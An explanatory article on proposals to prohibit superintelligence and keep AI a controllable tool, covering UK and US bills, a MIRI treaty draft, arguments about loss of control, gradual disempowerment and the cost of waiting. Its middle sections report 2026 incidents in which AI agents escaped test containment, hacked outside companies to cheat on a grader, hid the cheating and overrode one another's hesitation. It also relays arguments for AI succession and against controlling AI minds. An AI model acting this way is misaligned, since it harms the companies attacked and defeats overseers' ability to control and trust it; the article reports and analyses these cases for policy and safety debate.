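# Proposals to Keep Advanced AI a Controllable Tool

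## What it means to keep AI a tool, and who proposes it

Since 2024 several research groups, campaigners and legislators have proposed that governments prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most want the prohibition to last until people know how to control such a system, though one bill would make it permanent. Developers could still build other AI, including very powerful systems, as long as it remained a tool that serves purposes people set, stays under their control and does not pursue goals of its own. The proposers want to avoid creating a successor, an AI that takes over from humanity in deciding the future.

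### Models and agents

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Most modern AI, as *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains, is instead built around a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer runs an example through the network, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times with new examples. A chatbot's network first learns to predict the next word of a text, and later rounds of training reward it for helpful answers and finished tasks. The trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can copy it and run it.

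Nobody can debug a model's behaviour line by line, because nobody wrote it that way. Researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that are associated with particular inputs or outputs. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

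A narrow model, such as one trained to play chess, needs retraining before it can do anything else. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose, and each can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a blood test without retraining.

A model by itself turns an input into an output. Developers can make it into an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction, by putting it in a loop. A person states the goal. The model proposes a step, such as running some code or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. If you ask about flights to Lisbon, a chatbot can list some, while an agent with a credit card can also buy the ticket. An agent is more autonomous the longer the loop runs and the fewer steps a person looks at.

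### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Aguirre finds the phrase "human-level AI" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and instead reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Full AGI in this sense has all three at or above the level of the best people. Many useful systems have only one or two. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive, while a chatbot covers nearly every subject but responds only when prompted.

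Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) would be more capable than AGI. Aguirre imagines systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, process far more information at once and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. Such a system could replace a company or a state, rather than just a worker as AGI could. The exact definition varies between bills and treaties.

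The time between the two might be short. Designing better AI is itself a cognitive task, so AI that is good enough at it can help build a successor that is even better at it. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think that once AI carries out AI research, the loop might produce far more capable systems, possibly including superintelligence, within months or a couple of years.

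Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Large models take so many of these that people write the totals as powers of ten. Take 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach that total, and a thousand of them would need 12 days. (FLOP *per second* measures how fast a chip works. A limit on training usually counts the total.)

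Compute appears in nearly every plan because governments can count it and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But it is a rough measure of capability, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The MIRI group would therefore restrict some research as well as the size of training runs.

### A tool and a successor

Suppose a team of chemists wants a molecule that blocks one protein of a virus. They give an AI model the protein's structure, and it ranks ten million candidate molecules overnight. The chemists choose twenty to make and test. The model may be far better at this one job than any chemist, but it is still a tool because people chose its purpose, can check its answers in the lab, and would lose only some time if they switched it off.

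Suppose a drug company hands its research to a group of AI agents, then its purchasing, then its hiring, because the agents do each job better than the staff. The agents design their own next version. The directors approve plans they can no longer follow, and they can't slow down because their competitors have done the same. After some years the directors still have the legal right to switch the system off, but nobody left could run the company without the agents. If the same thing happens in banks, armies and ministries, AI rather than people will be deciding the future. In this example AI succeeds people through a gradual handover, but it could also do so by force, or because somebody set out to build a successor.

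The proposers use much the same contrast. In the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, says he wants people to keep the benefits of AI as a tool, "not as a successor species". Aguirre writes of a "replacement species". Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and resist shutdown, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* from Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service.

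AI can be dangerous even if it remains a tool. Scher and colleagues attribute most of AI's large-scale risks, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance, to people using it as an increasingly capable tool. They distinguish these from the risk that AIs "don't remain passive tools" and become able to disempower humanity permanently. The halt they propose is mainly a response to that risk.

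### AI in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, developers were running agents in large groups and had lost control of some of them. The best-known case became public in July. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, working on an assignment in a safety exercise, escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that they also tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that argues for a ban. The release also lists admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems.

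AI was also speeding up AI research, so the first part of the self-improvement loop was already running, with people still involved. In early November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

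### The proposals

The plan with the widest scope is ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024). It starts from the assumption that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and lays out a response in three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, or because some state or private group develops the technology anyway.
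- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** With the danger held off, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can have transformative AI under human control.

ControlAI then wrote draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its *Direct Institutional Plan*. Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament had asked the prime minister to back the bill, but that the government does not support it.

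Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank. His essay proposes that governments "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, chiefly through legal caps on compute, and that developers focus on what he calls Tool AI. In October 2025 his institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text and the institute's call for controllable AI tools in fields such as health, energy and education.

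MIRI has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the scale of AI training and stops research leading towards superintelligence. The treaty would include inspections because the parties do not trust each other.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed the American bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).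 Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

| Proposal | Author | Date | What it would ban | For how long | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | 2024 | Developing superintelligence | Meant to last 20 years | AI that people can control |
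| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | AGI and superintelligence | Until humanity has the science and institutions to go further safely, and chooses to | Tool AI, including very capable systems |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Controllable AI tools |
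| Draft international agreement | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Until it can proceed safely, potentially decades | Existing AI; narrow uses such as self-driving cars; smaller training runs, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Alex Sobel; drafted by ControlAI | September 2026 | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automated AI research | The clauses that create the offences set no end date | Other AI work, with precautions against dangerous skills |
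| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | September 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Ban permanent; pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules | AI below the pause threshold that lacks those traits; later, advanced AI with federal approval |

ControlAI wrote two of the six documents, and another two come from Aguirre and the institute he directs, so the six are not fully independent. The Statement is a single sentence that does not specify the means, while the MIRI draft includes treaty articles and chip counts. The American threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a temporary pause would apply, is ten times the MIRI limit, above which training would be illegal for as long as the agreement lasts.

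To succeed, any plan of this sort has to get through the same series of steps:

1. Decide whether AI should remain a tool at all.
2. Draw the line between the AI that the prohibition covers and the AI that it leaves alone.
3. Build capable AI that stays on the permitted side of that line.
4. Limit the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI.
5. Write the prohibition into national law.
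6. Get rival states and companies to agree to it, so that a halt in one country does not simply hand the lead to another.
7. Check that the parties comply, and respond when one of them defects, that is, breaks or leaves the agreement to gain an advantage over the rest.
8. Decide when the prohibition can end, if it ever can.

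## Deciding whether AI should remain a tool

The case for keeping AI a tool rests on five premises:

1. With present methods, nobody could control an AI agent far more capable than people.
2. A race to build such agents would hand power to the AI, whichever company or country finished first.
3. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI rebelling.
4. Losing control would be bad enough to justify giving up, or at least postponing, what superintelligence might bring.
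5. Ordinary safeguards and regulation would not prevent the loss, so governments need to prohibit superintelligence.

Someone could accept the first three, which are predictions, and still reject the proposals because they would welcome an AI successor or because they think too many people would die during the wait.

### Could anyone control a superintelligent agent?

Aguirre gives a full version of the loss-of-control argument in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says people have meaningful control of an AI system if they can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not have this control over a superintelligent agent.

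One reason to keep AI a tool is that agents may come into conflict with people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hard to reach after being switched off. An agent told to make money or reduce pollution therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody asked it to. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, compares this with corporations, which pursue profit and end up seeking political power to weaken regulation. Training may not do much to prevent this. Developers can reward a model for saying the right things, but Aguirre points out that a psychopath also knows what other people consider wrong, and can behave acceptably without caring about it. If a superintelligent agent did come into conflict with people, it would be faster than they are and better at strategy.

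Another reason applies even to an agent that wants to help. In one analogy, a chief executive lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks, pass for the company during an eight-hour night. The staff mean well, but they can't leave everything until morning, so they find ways to work around the boss. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive" when he discussed it in *Import AI 435* (2025). The executive could order everyone to wait for approval, but might then lose the market to a rival who didn't. This part of the argument therefore depends on Aguirre's remaining reason, that competition and the savings from delegation push people to loosen whatever control they have.

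Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that this approach would not work for superintelligence. On that view, a system with the wrong goals would stop people from changing them, so no one could fix it after the first failure.

Experiments give this argument limited support. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of traits that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of whether an AI can copy itself to other machines had conflicting results. The best study of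 situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, found evidence against it. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds to think its results would hold outside the laboratory.

Three of the six authors work at the institute Aguirre directs, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. "Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't mean the danger is improbable. The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025.

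Some critics doubt that an AI with its own goals would turn on people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties often end up cooperating or avoiding each other. That seems reasonable while each side needs something from the other or can seriously harm it. It is less clear why they would continue to do so once one side became far more capable than the other.

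But Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that AI companies' plans for alignment, meaning giving AI the goals its developers intend, might work. According to Tom Reed's summary of the interview for 80,000 Hours, Irving also said there was no compelling evidence that these plans would keep working as AI moved from human level to superintelligence. Aguirre himself thinks people might be able to control a superintelligence if developers proved mathematically how its software behaves and expanded its abilities slowly, but that this would require companies to work in almost the opposite way from now. The premise is therefore about present methods, and new research could overturn it.

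### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's similar cases bear on the first premise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how their controls failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face case were mostly instances of an unreleased research model and were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity problems, without internet access. They set up a message board, shared what they found and split up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm". They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

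The agents were cheating on a test of 898 problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had got it.

One agent paused after reasoning that it should not damage a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

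The first message on the board dates from 12 May, and an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the board by late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI's security staff did not receive the alert that exposed the operation until 19 July, about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold in August.

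Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because somebody had configured the test wrongly. Its three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

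- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and did not stop.
- **Mythos 5** worked out that its actions would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then talked itself out of it. It took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, realised that the company was real, and stopped.

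Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it has asked METR for an outside review. The order of the three models is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond two companies' test set-ups. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that British safety testers had also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

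OpenAI met some of Aguirre's five conditions for control of its agents and failed others. Its limits on their behaviour failed, and nobody overrode their decisions because nobody was watching. But staff could still shut the agents down and read their reasoning. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

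The incidents are good evidence that developers don't always use the controls they have, but weaker evidence that no control could work. The monitoring depends heavily on the agents writing down what they are doing, which should worry an optimist. These agents did so freely, but a more capable one that expected people to read its reasoning might not.

### Who would hold the power after a race

*Control Inversion* takes its name from the claim that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of giving it to users as a tool does. Aguirre writes that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it "for long if at all", and that being first would only decide who released it.

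His essay reaches the same conclusion by listing the ways a race can end. The racers might agree to stop, or an outside force might stop them. One might win and keep the others from catching up, they might destroy each other's ability to continue, or several might race on until they all had superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a clear win is unlikely, because rivals with nuclear weapons would see it coming and try to sabotage it. If everyone kept racing, they would have little time for the careful work that control requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that at most one party could win, and adds that the winner might be an AI that escaped control.

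This premise depends heavily on the one before it. If the winner could control its superintelligence, the winner would have the power after all, and a race might be rational for whoever was ahead. However, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that AGI controlled by a few people would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, since they could use it to take over covertly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. It concludes that, plausibly, nobody can be trusted with that much power. The same worry applies to very powerful tool AI, so keeping AI a tool does not by itself settle who gets to use it.

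### Losing control without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI ever turned hostile or suddenly became much more capable. The earlier example of the drug company, whose directors end up unable to run it without their agents, illustrates how this could happen.

They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and make laws, and partly because the systems need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore these people for ever. If AI does the work and funds the state, the pressure to serve people weakens. Losses of human influence can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on human workers can lobby a government that no longer depends on those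 workers' taxes.

People could lose control of AI without anyone wanting to. Aguirre describes a manager or military commander whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. Refusing to do the same means losing, so the manager or commander follows the AI's advice, which keeps being good. Eventually their job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". By then, he thinks, people could no more switch off the AI than the internet or capitalism.

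*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI will keep advancing without interruption as it displaces people. This assumption looks weak, because building AI takes chip factories, power stations, investors and political tolerance, and a society in which most people had lost their income might stop providing them. But an interruption would have to come early enough to matter, and the companies and officials who gained from AI would have reasons to prevent it.

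There is little direct evidence about this kind of loss. Uuk and colleagues left it out of their review, and tests of a single model reveal little about what happens when a million organisations each hand over a little more to AI. Because the loss is spread across so many organisations, it is also hard for the proposals to prevent. A ban on superintelligence would slow the process, but companies could still hand over many decisions to weaker AI that remained legal.

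### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over how much authority to hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some of Anthropic's employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason, as in the case for self-driving cars, that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide looks irrational or even unethical.

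Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he argued for letting AI make decisions when lives and safety are at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

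Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, only some of whom welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is desirable in many cases to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He accused his rivals of repeating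 slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

The distinction between governing and doing a task is clear enough for one car or one drug, but much less clear for a thousand tasks at once. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that enough delegated tasks add up to governing. Amodei also has a point about the slogans, since all of these companies sell agents and a belief in human agency doesn't determine which decisions an agent may make.

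### Would a successor be so bad?

Some people accept that AI will take over and don't mind. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can decide to stop; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

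Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI as a rival or as humanity's offspring, and be proud of it. Parents try to give their children good values, but they don't expect to control their lives once they're grown. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected humanity's artificial descendants to outgrow and replace it. According to Max Tegmark, who was present and describes the exchange in *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital life.

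The proposals are meant to make the first step in Sutton's argument false. If the main AI powers agreed to stop and could check on each other, the rest of his argument would be much weaker, at least for a time. Even if he is right that succession will eventually happen, it matters a great deal whether it happens in ten years or a thousand, and what follows it.

The comparison with children also assumes that the successor would have something in common with its parents, or at least have experiences worth having. Nobody knows how to check this. An AI could be better than people at acquiring power and yet feel nothing, in which case the succession would leave nobody to enjoy the world. Another objection is that most people, unlike most parents, have not chosen to have a successor. In a passage that Clark quotes from *Control Inversion*, Aguirre complains that a handful of corporations are gambling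 with everyone's future "without any meaningful wider buy-in".

### What waiting would cost

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the view that superintelligence is dangerous, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a case for building it anyway. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because everybody alive is already going to die of something and superintelligence might cure ageing. Critics of AI say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as Clark (2026) quotes him in *Import AI 445*.

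A simplified calculation shows how the argument works. The average person alive today has perhaps 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence ends ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, the same as a young adult's in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it gives people (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 if they never build it. Building it therefore gives a higher life expectancy as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

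That result is startling, but it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most of the proposals would wait. Around 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the risk of catastrophe today is 20%, waiting one year pays off for people alive now if it brings the risk below about 19.4%, since 0.9925 × (1 − 0.194) ≈ 0.80. A 20-year wait, the period that ControlAI proposes, would cost about 14% of today's people their chance. It would have to bring the risk below about 7%. (The true bar is somewhat stricter, because today's population grows older while it waits.)

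| Choice, if the risk today is 20% | People alive today who die while waiting | Risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 year | 0.75% | 19.4% |
| Wait 20 years | 14% | 7% |
| Wait 20 years, with tool AI halving the death rate | 7% | 14% |

The last row matters for the tool path. If AI that people control can find many of the cures, fewer people die because of the wait, and safety research needs to achieve less to justify it. But if only superintelligence can find them, or if a badly run prohibition also stops useful medical AI, Bostrom's argument is stronger.

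Bostrom's own models also account for progress in safety, a better quality of life, people caring less about distant years, and extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The prohibition plans would stop before anyone had AGI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

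The answer depends mainly on whom the calculation counts. Bostrom includes only people who already exist, and he warns in a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would need to consider other factors. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that, if future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A defender of the new paper can answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who don't exist yet. That is true, but voters care about their grandchildren, and most would probably not accept a one-in-five chance that everyone dies in return for a longer life.

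### A mind kept as a tool

If an AI has interests of its own, keeping it as a tool can look like servitude. The anarchist writer William Gillis, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, calls the need for control a trap that "suffocates everything else", and would rather give the universe "over to agency". Human Iterations' *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019) compares the wish to control AI minds with the old practice of beating children until they discipline themselves. It also disputes Bostrom's view that intelligence doesn't make anyone good. If very intelligent beings tend towards better values, controlling them is cruel and unnecessary.

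It would be rash to rely on that tendency, because a being can understand morality perfectly well and still not act on it, like Aguirre's psychopath. But the moral objection to keeping AI a tool doesn't depend on that tendency, because a being can have interests without being wise or kind.

A more promising reply is to avoid creating such beings. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010, under the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, that people should not build machines to which they would owe moral obligations. Tool AI, as its proponents define it, has no goals of its own, which might make it less likely to have interests that people could violate. But nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI can suffer, and a system could conceivably have experiences without long-term goals. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have also warned against building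 an AI with a mind like a person's and designing it to enjoy serving. They think this would wrong the AI, much as raising a child to be a contented servant would wrong the child.

Having interests also doesn't entail a right to rule. People owe animals decent treatment without giving them political power, and a state can protect immigrants' rights before it lets them vote. So someone who takes the moral status of AI seriously could still support a prohibition, because it would leave time to find out what these systems are before companies make billions of copies of them. They could not easily support keeping AI a tool forever, regardless of what the research finds.

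### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton also want AI to remain a tool, but they deny that this requires a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions needed time to adapt. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that power is what matters. People determine that power when they choose what the AI has access to. They expect much of future work to consist of supervising AI. The methods would include audits, monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic cut-offs, many of which industry already uses for other dangerous machines.

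"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting who may develop AI because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave the technology in a few hands. If one of those few failed, everyone would be exposed. The paper prefers making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, which would also help if its forecast of gradual change is wrong.

Their position is closer to the proposers' than this suggests. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology.

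The 2026 break-ins fit part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Familiar methods such as monitoring and access limits would have prevented much of the damage, and OpenAI already used some of them elsewhere. But slow adoption, the main reason they are calm about AI, gave no protection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released, so no hospital, bank or regulator had a chance to be cautious about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore needs somebody to supervise what developers do with AI before they release it.

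## Drawing the line between permitted and prohibited AI

Anyone who supervises AI before its release has to know which systems to stop, and a ban must define those systems in writing, clearly enough for an engineer to follow and a court to apply. Lawmakers can define them by what they can do, by properties an inspector can observe, or by the activity of building them.

A definition based on capability comes closest to describing what the proposers fear. It covers a dangerous system regardless of how it was made, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. But nobody can reliably judge a system's capabilities before it exists. Larger training runs produce better models in a fairly regular way, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti points out that developers can't use these laws to predict at what size a model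 will program at a given human level or start to persuade people. He compares this with the study of heat before anyone had a temperature scale. A company might therefore learn that it had built something illegal only by testing the finished system. Aguirre calls this sequence "a dangerous road" because a company that has paid for a system will want to use it, and others will want to steal it.

Properties are easier to inspect. An official can find out whether a system acts without a person's approval, how many subjects it covers, and whether somebody wrote it by hand or trained it. But these properties are only loosely related to how dangerous a system is, most are matters of degree, and a customer may be able to add one to a system after it has been inspected.

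A ban on an activity, such as very large training runs, is the easiest kind to apply in advance. Developers know at the time whether they are complying, and inspectors can step in before anything dangerous exists. But the ban also stops harmless work, and it may miss dangers that come from activities it doesn't list.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. He wants the definition of the prohibited class to be "as crisp as possible" and would leave the grey areas to strong regulators. Partly for that reason, most of the plans mix all these methods.

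### Superintelligence as a legal term

Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. A system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It is also superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

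Critics object that "match or exceed" may already cover existing models, hence *Reason*'s headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. They have a good case, because a current chatbot matches most people at translation, programming, summarising contracts and answering medical questions, which is a broad range by any ordinary standard. The summary also doesn't specify which humans the AI has to match. Aguirre makes the same complaint about "human-level" AI in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*.

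A literal reading would also conflict with the rest of the bill. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently but only pause "advanced" AI, which could later get federal approval. If the permanent ban covers the leading chatbots, the government would have little left to approve.

The sponsors' press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. A judge might also infer from the word "superintelligence" that Congress meant something more powerful. *Bond v. United States* (2014) is a loose precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to apply a law against chemical weapons to a woman who had smeared irritants on a rival's door knob, although the law's definition literally covered it. Casar might not want such a lenient reading, since he has said that some existing models are too powerful to control properly. Still, people who face prison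 shouldn't have to guess which threshold the law sets. Replacing "match or exceed" with "far exceed", and "a broad range" with "nearly all", would remove most of the problem.

The other half of the definition describes the right danger, but no laboratory can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity. "Undermining" a government is also vague enough to cover an AI that produces effective propaganda.

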